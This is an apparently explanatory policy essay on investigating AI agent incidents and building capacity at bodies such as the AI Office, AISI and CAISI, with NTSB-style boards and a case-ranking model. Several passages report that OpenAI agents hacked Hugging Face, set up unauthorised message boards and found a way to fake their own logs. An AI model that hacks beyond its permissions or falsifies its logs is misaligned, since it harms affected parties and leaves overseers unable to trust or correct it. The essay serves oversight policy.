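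METR still can't compel companies to cooperate, so its next investigation needs another invitation. The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected their decisions while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms, and wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board.

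### The regulator

A regulator can investigate without being invited. The AI Office, for example, can order access and inspect premises. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) comparable powers. According to Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, DHS could order companies to keep model weights and telemetry, the automatic record of what a system does, and could carry out audits, inspections and forensic reviews. A company could appeal an order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

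These powers apply only when a legal threshold is met, however, and neither California's reporting law nor the Kill Switch Act seems to cover the Hugging Face breach. Notifying a regulator doesn't guarantee an inquiry either. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent external investigation.

Fear of fines makes engineers guarded with a regulator, whereas METR's investigators found the researchers they spoke to forthcoming. A regulator is also badly placed to examine its own part in an accident. If it had received a warning beforehand and not acted on it, the public would need someone else to find that out.

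### Boards without enforcement powers

In American transport, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can subpoena evidence but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration. The NTSB's governing statute bars courts from admitting any part of its accident reports in a civil suit for damages. Engineers can therefore explain a mistake to the board without its report becoming evidence in such a suit, although the plaintiff can still seek the underlying facts.

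Congress took more than one attempt to design the NTSB. In Senate testimony, Herr (2024) said that the first American body for investigating civil aviation accidents dates from the 1920s and that the NTSB emerged only in the 1970s, after long fights over its membership, size and independence.

Herr was testifying about the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2021 as a rough equivalent for hacking. The board brought together officials and private experts within DHS and completed three reviews, covering a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ hacking group, and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In the Microsoft case, it concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and criticised its security culture. The board had no subpoena power, but it was able to reach these conclusions because Microsoft cooperated.

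The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing at which senators discussed the board's weaknesses. Herr, then at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, favoured giving the board subpoena power because companies may withhold information to protect their profits. Another witness disagreed, the Washington Times (2024) reported. The newspaper also expected conflicts of interest to be hard to remove, since security experts move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients. AI has the same problem, probably in a worse form, because the people who best understand frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them, or used to.

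The board's legal footing mattered more than its powers. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have made the board permanent, but Congress didn't enact it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members while they were examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telecoms companies. Four Democratic senators later asked DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

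Two bills would create a successor by statute. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September (Johnson; ExecutiveGov). Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November (Infosecurity Magazine; ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*).

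| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board (2021–2025) | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent agency | Within DHS, without a statute | Independent, coordinating with the Commerce secretary | Within CISA, by statute |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate; at most three from one party | Officials and private experts | Five, confirmed by the Senate; at most three from one party | Bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
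| Subpoena power | Yes | No | Yes | None in the published summaries |
| Subject | Transport accidents | Major cyber incidents | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of regulation | Major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI |
| Legal effect of findings | Recommendations; courts can't admit its reports in damages suits | Recommendations | Public report; no finding of fault or liability | Recommendations; no finding of liability |

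Markey's bill copies the NTSB's membership rules and would give the board its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would also set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Because the board's remit would cover regulatory failures, it could investigate whether an agency had ignored a warning.

The ROOT CAUSE board would depend much more on its host, CISA. The agency has lost nearly 1,000 people, roughly a third of its workforce, since January 2025, according to House Democrats cited in MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. The board would also have to examine CISA itself if an AI agent broke into a federal network that CISA helps to protect.

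The ROOT CAUSE board would need a majority vote to open a case, and the bill calls for published selection criteria. The vote makes it harder for a chairman to start an inquiry for political reasons, and the criteria help Congress see when the board has avoided a case it should have taken. But votes take time, and evidence about agents can be lost quickly. In the Hugging Face case, automatic resets of the agents' computing environments had already erased some of the record. A duty to preserve data would therefore have to begin when the developer discovers the incident, before any vote.

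Both bills also take a narrow view of AI incidents, focusing on hacking, so neither board would be likely to investigate the death in the triage example, which involved no hacking. Markey's board might not even cover the Hugging Face breach. Johnson describes its remit as agent-led hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously either. ExecutiveGov's summary is broader and says only that the board would look "particularly" at critical infrastructure. Congress could apply the NTSB model to every kind of AI accident, but it would have to write a broader remit.

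### Lawsuits, prosecutors and GovAI's proposals

GovAI's September brief recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. Alongside its trial of safe harbours, it recommends preserving data, attributing actions to particular agents more reliably and following up on fixes. Two serious objections are that candid findings may help people sue the developer and that a criminal or national security inquiry may need to come first.

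The objection about lawsuits has become stronger since the brief appeared. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law leaves it unclear who is responsible when an agent hacks. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) want to settle this with the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy has spoken of prison for executives. A good investigation would examine what the developer knew beforehand. If it found, for example, that senior staff had known about the unauthorised message boards in May, a prosecutor would want to use that finding.

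An independent inquiry can overcome this objection if the law protects its report as the NTSB's statute does. A promise not to assign fault, which both bills contain, gives less protection. A board could avoid the word "negligent" and still write that the developer left a known flaw unfixed for two months, and a plaintiff would quote that. The drafters would need to say explicitly that courts can't admit the report as evidence. Victims would lose little, since they could still demand the developer's logs and question its staff.

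The NTSB's statute also gives the FBI priority if the Attorney General finds that an accident may have been an intentional crime, although the board may continue its own work. This rule would suit a case in which a criminal gang directed the agents. It fits the Hugging Face breach less well because no person seems to have intended the breach, so the board would keep the lead. The Hawley-Murphy bill would complicate matters by making poor safeguards a crime. Safety investigators who need candid answers might then interview the same engineers in the same week as criminal investigators gathering evidence, and lawyers would advise the engineers to say little to either. Congress should settle the order of these inquiries before it passes both kinds of law.

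Preserving data is the easiest of GovAI's proposals to defend, because prosecutors and safety investigators both need the records. Developers might object to storing evidence for their opponents, which is a good reason to make the duty compulsory. METR's experience suggests that logs should record the time of each action. The transcripts lacked these times, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the team had to estimate them. Developers should also store the logs where agents can't reach them, and keep the model itself in a form that investigators can run under supervision, which METR could not do. A stored copy of a dangerous model would be a target for theft, but the developer could keep it encrypted and let investigators use it only on site.

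Better attribution would have helped as well. The investigators had to trace messages through names the agents had made up for themselves, such as PHASEONE10841. The only apparent legal objection to labelling agents properly is that a label might also help a plaintiff.

A safe harbour is the most direct answer to the fear of lawsuits. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. If the protection covers only the report, the company still faces claims based on facts that others find independently, so its lawyers will remain cautious. If it covers the conduct, a reckless developer could escape paying Hugging Face by confessing promptly. Protecting only the report seems better, even though companies would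 disclose less. An American safe harbour also would not bind an Australian prosecutor. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible when nobody knows how much more companies would disclose.

GovAI would also make developers plan how to fix their failures and have somebody check that they did, which METR's agreement left out. The lawsuit objection is weak here. American federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, and a prosecutor has no good reason to want a dangerous fault left open during a case. Finding someone to do the checking is harder. When the NTSB makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must respond formally within 90 days. A new AI board would have no equivalent regulator to write to unless Congress also passed something like the FRONTIER Act, with its Under Secretary for AI Security.

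GovAI's last demand, that lessons reach the rest of the industry, raises security concerns. Other developers need to know that agents found a way to fake their own logs, but attackers or other agents could also learn the technique from a full description. METR's published report handles this reasonably well by explaining what the agents achieved and leaving out some details. A board could do the same and give the complete version to developers that agree to protect it.

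## What does an oversight body need before it can take the hard cases?

An investigator needs the capacity to read a developer's logs as well as the right to see them. After the Hugging Face breach, METR's team used AI agents running on one of OpenAI's own models to do most of that reading. Before a government sends its hard cases to a "better-resourced" body, it should know which resources the body has. There are at least eight to consider, and an outsider can check each of them before any case arrives.

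| What the body needs | How to check | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | How many people can design and run a test of a model themselves? | Officials accept the developer's explanation because they can't test another one |
| Computing power | Can the body rerun a system thousands of times at its own expense? | Officials try a few examples and miss a fault that appears once in a thousand runs |
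| Access to models and logs | Can it get the version that failed, with its logs, within days? | The developer replaces the version and the evidence disappears |
| Legal powers | Can it demand records from every company involved and order a repair? | Companies can decline to answer or ignore the findings |
| Security clearance | How many testers may see secret information on weapons and cyberattacks? | Testers can't judge how much a dangerous answer gives away |
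| Steady money | Does the funding last longer than the longest case? | Staff leave in the middle of an investigation |
| Independence | Who can dismiss the head, stop a report or withhold the next contract? | Staff soften their findings, or nobody believes them |
| Enough cases | How many similar cases did the staff handle last year? | Nobody can tell an odd result from a normal one |

Many oversight bodies have legal powers but may lack the expertise to use them. EU law lets market surveillance authorities demand a high-risk system's source code as a last resort. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS says that about 2,000 bodies hold this power, including Greece's recycling agency and a regional workplace safety office in northern Finland. CMS doubts that most of them could interpret the code, which may be enormous and may change continuously.

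CAISI, the US testing centre, has technical expertise but lacks authority. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But neither developers nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to listen to it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

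Some of the eight also conflict with each other. AISI, the British institute, advertises many technical roles as open to nearly all nationalities, which widens its choice of candidates. But foreign recruits usually find it harder to get security clearance, so an institute like this probably needs a smaller cleared group inside a larger open one. AISI does have links to the intelligence services through the interim director it appointed in September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

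An oversight body needs experience with enough cases, which is easy to forget because money can't buy it. If the EU had 54 hard cases in a year, spread evenly across its 27 member states, each country would see two. An official who has examined only two failed triage tools doesn't know which unusual log entries are normal.

### Staff and money at the AI Office, AISI and CAISI

The AI Office has about 145 employees, according to a Commission official cited in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. About half work in the two units that enforce the AI Act. One covers regulation and compliance, and the other examines the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Together the two units had 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

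*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety unit at 36 people. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen as telling a member of parliament that the unit had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The official who took over in January has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico.

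These units already have plenty to do. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set, on safety and security, went to developers the Commission has not named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The second set alone leaves about two enforcement staff per company, and the high-risk rules have not yet produced any cases.

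Eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the team of 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units. These numbers come from people who want stricter enforcement, and they are closer to negotiating positions than to measurements of the workload. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

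The Commission's own plans are more modest. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 more people for centralised enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test new systems. In the call for applicants it opened in the summer of 2026, the Commission expects about 40 posts during 2027, and only if the budget allows (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the expansion at 38, probably counting the same posts. If nobody leaves, the two units would have about 110 people when the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring begin in December 2027.

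AISI is larger, though it has no law to enforce. In August 2025 it said it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's initial €46.5 million. By July 2026, according to Transformer's article on CAISI, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If AISI's headcount had not changed much, CAISI had fewer than 85 people.

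CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Proposals to raise this range from $20 million to $100 million a year. NIST asked for an increase from $11 million (slightly above FedScoop's figure) to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). H.R. 9363, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, would provide $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. FedScoop reported that the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029.

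Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment to H.R. 9363 for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Even if Congress authorises that amount, it would still have to appropriate the money separately, and it could provide less.

CAISI also depends on NIST, which has lost more than 700 positions since January 2025, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The request that would more than double CAISI's budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

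CAISI's leadership has been even less steady than its money. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months into the job, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader. CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026). Nobody outside government can check unpublished findings, and a developer that dislikes a result can dismiss it as political.

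### Competing with AI companies for staff

The AI Office recently advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, and its employees pay little tax. According to Transformer's report on the Office's hiring, technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and a few earn hundreds of millions of dollars. At $1 million each, ten such people would use up CAISI's entire budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

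Pay is only one of the AI Office's hiring problems. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance nationalities among its staff. AISI can pay more than the usual civil service rates, and its founders freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

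The European Union's lawmakers recognised the problem when they gave the AI Office more work. Recital 29 of the July 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to provide adequate resources, including enough "permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise". But a recital doesn't create a legal duty by itself, and this one doesn't change the EU's budget procedure. The posts in the Commission's call are temporary, with one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to six years in total. Someone who starts in January 2027 would need an extension about a month after the first high-risk rules take effect.

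### How far the member states have got

Article 70 of the AI Act puts a firmer duty on member states than the recital puts on the Commission. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, national authorities must have permanent expert staff, adequate technical and financial resources, and the necessary infrastructure, and must work independently and without bias. The article sets no minimum number of staff.

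Many countries have not yet reached the hiring stage. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both authorities the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to approve testing organisations: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve others, including France, Germany and Spain, had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

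Other counts look better because they measure something else. CMS counts 2,000 authorities and concludes that the states complied, but it includes the regulators that already check toys, lifts, fertilisers and other products. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published on 1 September, lists 72 bodies across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its database shows one leading authority each for Austria and Belgium, which had formally appointed none in June. Either the two governments acted over the summer or the database includes bodies they had only announced.

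Two-thirds of the countries in the database divide the work among existing sector regulators, and about a quarter give most of it to one body. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and planned a national AI office to coordinate them, while Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner. Spain set up a new AI agency in 2023, and Poland's draft law would create a commission on the development and safety of AI.

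A country's need for AI specialists depends partly on whether it spreads them across sector regulators or puts them in one body. If Ireland put one AI expert in each of its 15 bodies, it would need 15 experts, and none would have a colleague in the same office to check a test. A single body with five experts could put two on a difficult case, though it would know less about medicines and lifts. Sector regulators could also borrow experts from a central team, and Ireland's national office may end up working this way.

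Much less is public about the authorities' funding than about which authorities have been named. *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025) quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss in the European Parliament, as saying in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke". Zenner said countries that already struggled to fund their data protection agencies were losing technical staff to technology companies, and that authorities would need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate. That would make them ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028 at the earliest, around the time the high-risk rules start. Zenner also doubted that even countries with money would spend it on enforcement, because their governments are investing heavily in AI companies.

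Zenner was drawing on his experience in Brussels, not on national budgets. But the official counts can't disprove his claim, because they record which office has the job, and a country with a designated authority may still employ nobody who can test a model.

### Ways to build capacity

An oversight body that needs more people can charge for its work, borrow staff or hire outsiders, but each option makes it depend on whoever provides the money or labor.

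Charging companies for oversight seems the fairest method because it spares taxpayers the cost of reviewing some of the world's richest firms. The AI Office can already recover its costs, but only when it finds a breach, which gives officials a small but unhealthy reason to prefer that outcome. A flat annual fee for every large developer would remove this incentive, but the regulator's income would then depend on a few companies and would fall whenever one left the market or shrank below the threshold for paying.

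Member states can pay for expertise case by case. They can consult a scientific panel of up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. According to Pinto, members must have scientific or technical expertise and be independent of AI providers. The July amendment sets any fee a member state pays them at the level the Commission would have to pay. This helps a small country that needs an expert for two weeks a year. But 27 countries and the AI Office share the panel, and they are likely to want the same few specialists after a major incident.

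Secondments bring in people who would never take a permanent government job. Kratsios wants an organisation that can recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The BRIDGE AI Act, which Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee introduced on 18 November, would set up a pilot programme at CISA. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the pilot would recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and research institutions. CISA has lost staff, and MeriTalk reported in April that the administration had also proposed cutting its budget by $707 million. A pilot that brings in a few dozen specialists would not make up for losses on that scale.

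An engineer on loan from a developer may go back to that developer, or may hope to join another, and will probably be careful about offending either. Governments can keep such people off cases that involve a former or likely future employer. The Trump administration went much further with Burns. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk. A rule that strict would exclude many of the best candidates. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, AISI's senior staff include people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and one of the AI Office's early safety recruits came from Google.

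Borrowing staff from another authority avoids the conflict of interest but leaves that authority short-staffed. If the AI Office borrows Denmark's best investigator for a year, Denmark is less able to notice the next case it should refer.

### Who pays the outside evaluator

Outside evaluators are the quickest source of skilled people, but whoever pays them gains some influence over them. The White House Accord lets each company choose its evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act would do much the same, so the evaluator's next contract depends on the company it has just judged. A multi-year contract that the company can't cancel after a bad report would reduce that influence, though the company could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

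An evaluator can also refuse payment from the developer, as METR did when it examined OpenAI's agents. It then needs donors, who may lose interest or have their own views about AI. It may still rely on the developer for data and computing, as METR did, and the developer may not invite it back after a harsh report.

Public money frees the evaluator from the company but exposes it to ministers, who can stop a report, as CAISI discovered in June.

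A pooled fund might be the best of these options. Developers would pay into it according to their size, and a public body would assign an evaluator to each case, so that no company chose its own. The public body might still favour evaluators who cause no trouble. To limit that, it could publish its assignments, and evaluators would need a legal right to publish any findings that aren't dangerous or confidential. The scheme also needs enough evaluators to choose from, and few organisations can currently evaluate the most advanced models.

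The AI Office may soon know more about how such arrangements work in practice, because the safety requests it sent to developers in August also covered independent external evaluations.

### What only the developer can do

Much of the work of reviewing a model requires access to it, and only part requires a developer's resources. A developer could object that equipping an oversight body is pointless because nobody else has the people and machines to review its models. Its staff built the model, it owns the hardware, and it can outbid any government for experts. This objection is serious, given that CAISI has $10 million a year, but it treats all review work as one task.

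In the triage case, an investigator would want to know when the company updated the tool, what its own tests showed before the update, and whether anyone had complained. The investigator can learn all of that from documents, logs and interviews, which requires legal access but no special equipment. Rerunning the tool on past admissions takes some computing power, but the investigator can do it remotely on the company's servers, without a copy of the model. The same applies to checking whether a developer followed its own safety plan.

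METR's inquiry at OpenAI, which relied mostly on transcripts and interviews, shows roughly what this kind of work costs. OpenAI provided the model use for free, but at full price it would have cost about $400,000, or 4% of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI could pay for one or two such inquiries a year now, and for many more with $100 million.

An outside body with a small fraction of a developer's resources can also find faults that matter to the developer. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI. AISI's larger staff may explain the difference, although the administration's restrictions on CAISI may also have contributed. The documents don't show how many faults AISI missed.

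The objection is stronger for questions about training. Suppose the investigator suspects that one stage of training taught the model behind the triage tool to treat a missing fever as a sign of good health. The direct test is to retrain the model without that stage and compare the results. For a large model, only the developer has the hardware and software to do this. The investigator could design the experiment, have the developer run it, and withhold some test cases so the developer can't prepare for them. The investigator would still be relying on the developer to run the experiment honestly, though someone on site could partly check this.

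Investigators can often narrow down when a fault arose without paying to retrain the model. Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training, and investigators can test these in sequence to find the first copy with the fault. If a law required developers to keep the copies for a few years and let reviewers run them, reviewers could answer some of the most expensive questions by testing the copies. Storing old copies and protecting them from theft as carefully as the current model would be small expenses for a company that can afford to train the model.

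The developer's advantage is hardest to overcome when a reviewer has to show that a model can't do something. Finding the limits of a model's hacking ability can take months of work by people who know the model well, and a team with 30 days will probably underestimate that ability. If the team gets the model to break into a test network, it has shown that the model can do so, but a failed attempt could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the team ran out of time. A reviewer should therefore publish how long it spent and what it tried along with any reassuring result.

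## How should cases be chosen when the specialist body cannot review them all?

A specialist body with a few dozen technical staff will receive more cases than it can review well. American federal agencies alone reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to figures Caputo cites. Suppose a specialist body has 1,000 hours of staff time a month, roughly the work of seven people. If it spent only 50 hours on each high-impact use, it would need 22 months to review them all, without looking at any private products. Legal thresholds such as computing power determine which cases are eligible for review, but they don't rank them.

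### Review gain

A specialist body's review helps only to the extent that it is better than the review a case would otherwise get, so taking the most dangerous cases first may not do the most good.

Let H be the harm to expect from a system if nobody catches its fault. (If officials aren't sure there is a fault, H is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance of one.) The ordinary body has a chance p_L of catching the fault, and the specialist has a chance p_S. Ordinary review therefore averts H × p_L on average, and specialist review averts H × p_S. The difference is the review gain:

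review gain = H × (p_S − p_L)

The gain is negative when the ordinary body is better at finding the fault. An expert on language models may well be worse than a medical device inspector at finding a fault in radiotherapy software. The formula also assumes that somebody fixes every fault the reviewer catches. If the specialist can't order a repair, p_S should be the chance that it finds the fault and persuades somebody to act, which may be much lower.

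Cases also take different amounts of time. If a case needs t hours of the specialist's time, its gain per hour is H × (p_S − p_L) / t. The specialist should take cases in order of gain per hour until its hours run out, and should refuse any case with no gain. If it spends an hour on a case that averts 1 unit of harm per hour while a case that averts 2 waits, moving that hour to the second case would avert more harm. Officials can repeat the swap until no hour has a better use.

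### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Harm is in expected serious injuries, and the specialist has 1,000 hours this month.

| Type of case | Cases | H | p_L | p_S | Gain per case | Hours per case | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hospital triage tools built on a general-purpose model | 4 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5 | 200 | 0.025 |
| B: symptom-checking apps | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.016 |
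| D: radiotherapy software | 2 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −2 | 200 | −0.010 |

The specialist first reviews the four type A cases, which takes 800 hours and averts 20 injuries. It spends the other 200 hours on four type B cases, which averts 3.2 more, for a total of 23.2. The remaining type B cases and both type D cases stay with the ordinary bodies.

If the specialist took the highest-stakes cases first, it would start with the two type D cases, which would use 400 hours and lead to four more injuries than if it had left them alone. The remaining 600 hours would cover three type A cases and avoid 15 injuries. The net gain would be 11 injuries avoided, less than half the earlier total.

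The last hours in the first plan avert 0.016 injuries each, and an extra hour would avert the same number. Economists call this the shadow price of an hour. Officials can use it to turn down a new case that would avert fewer injuries per hour, and to show a finance ministry what more staff would achieve. Another 300 hours a month would cover the six remaining type B cases and avert 4.8 injuries. Hours beyond that would avert nothing, because only type D cases would be left.

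Officials are most likely to get p_L wrong, because the ordinary authority has reasons to misstate it. An overloaded office may exaggerate a case's difficulty to get rid of it, while a proud one may understate the difficulty. Suppose officials put the ordinary authority's chance with radiotherapy software at 0.3 instead of 0.8. Type D would then appear to prevent 0.04 injuries per hour and go to the top of the list. The true gain for the month would fall from 23.2 to 11, the same as if officials had ranked cases by stakes.

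Other mistakes matter much less. Suppose the ordinary body's real chance with triage tools is 0.4 instead of 0.2, so that type A averts 0.015 injuries per hour and should rank just below type B. The original plan would then avert 15.2 injuries, compared with 15.4 under the best possible plan of three type A cases and eight type B cases. Since confusing two types with similar value per hour makes almost no difference, officials should put most of their effort into identifying cases that the specialist would handle worse than the ordinary body.

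This variant also shows a flaw in the rule. If the specialist took cases strictly in order of gain per hour, it would review all ten type B cases and two of type A, for a gain of only 14. The remaining 100 hours would be too few for another type A case. Because cases cannot be split, officials should check whether a small swap would use those hours.

The ranking changes completely if the ordinary body is not allowed to act. Where the EU's AI Office has exclusive competence, no other authority supervises the provider under the AI Act, so p_L is in effect zero for the provider's part of the case. In the example, the ordinary bodies alone would avert 60 of the 120 injuries expected from all 16 cases, and the specialist's help would raise that to 83.2. If the specialist had exclusive competence over all 16 cases and the same 1,000 hours, it could avert at most 57.4. Giving every case to the better-equipped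 body would then avert fewer injuries than having no specialist. This comparison favors the ordinary bodies by assuming they have time for all their cases, but a legislature that grants exclusive competence without enough hours still risks this outcome.

### What waiting costs

The example assumes that every case arrives on the first of the month. Real cases arrive unevenly, and the specialist builds up a backlog in busy weeks that it can't always clear in quiet ones. In the simplest standard queue model, one team takes cases in order, and arrival and review times are random. If the team receives a cases a month and can clear m, the average time from arrival to finish is 1 / (m − a) months.

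If the team can clear ten cases a month and eight arrive, a case takes half a month on average. With 9.5 arrivals, an increase of less than a fifth, it takes two months, which is four times as long. With 9.9 arrivals the average is ten months, and with ten the backlog grows without limit. The review itself takes only about three days at any of these arrival rates, so at 9.5 arrivals a file spends 95% of its time waiting.

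Waiting reduces the review gain because a faulty tool goes on doing harm until someone acts. Suppose a type A triage tool would cause its ten injuries evenly over ten months, and the ordinary body could act on it immediately. The ordinary body would avert two injuries on average. A specialist that finished its review after half a month would avert 6.65, a gain of 4.65. If the review took two months, the gain would be 3.6. If it took more than a little over seven months, it would have been better to leave the case with the ordinary body.

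The simplest way for a specialist body to leave room for incidents is to keep some capacity in reserve. A body that could clear ten cases should plan to accept about eight. In quiet weeks, staff can build tests or train colleagues from other authorities, and drop that work when an incident arrives. When its queue gets longer, the body can also raise the minimum gain per hour of work it requires to accept a case.

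An emergency lane adds little delay for other cases if few cases use it. Suppose one of the 9.5 cases a month is an emergency, and the team starts it as soon as it finishes its current case. Under the same model, the emergency takes about six days instead of two months, while the average for other cases rises only from 2 months to 2.2. If half of all cases count as emergencies, the others take 3.7 months. Entry to the lane should therefore depend on a specific criterion, such as ongoing harm that somebody has the power to stop.

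Deadlines don't give the specialist body more hours for review, so the default when time runs out matters. Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer could then deploy. For most referrals, it would be better to return the case to the ordinary body, along with the power to act and whatever the specialist body has learned. Even in type A cases, the ordinary body's 0.2 chance of catching the fault is better than no chance. But it makes more sense to keep the few products that could do irreversible harm off the market until the review ends.

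### Checking the cases left behind

Nobody rechecks the cases that a specialist body turns down, so its sorting mistakes stay hidden. If the ordinary authority then approves a faulty app, officials may learn of the fault only when somebody gets hurt, and perhaps not even then. Hospitals have the same trouble detecting when ambulance crews have taken badly injured patients to the wrong place.

To find these mistakes, the specialist can set aside some hours to review a random sample of the cases it would otherwise leave. The sample has to be random because officials who pick suspicious-looking cases learn only about the kinds of fault they already suspect. In the worked example, spending 50 hours a month on one random case would displace one type B case. If the random case brought no gain, this would reduce the 23.2 injuries averted by at most 0.8.

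Random checks of the cases left behind can take years to reveal much. If officials have wrongly sorted 5% of those cases, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of the errors. Reducing that chance below 5% takes a sample of about 60, or five years at one case a month. Authorities in several countries could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

### Randomised workplace inspections

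Some regulators outside AI have already tested ways to choose cases. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that chose some inspections by lottery.

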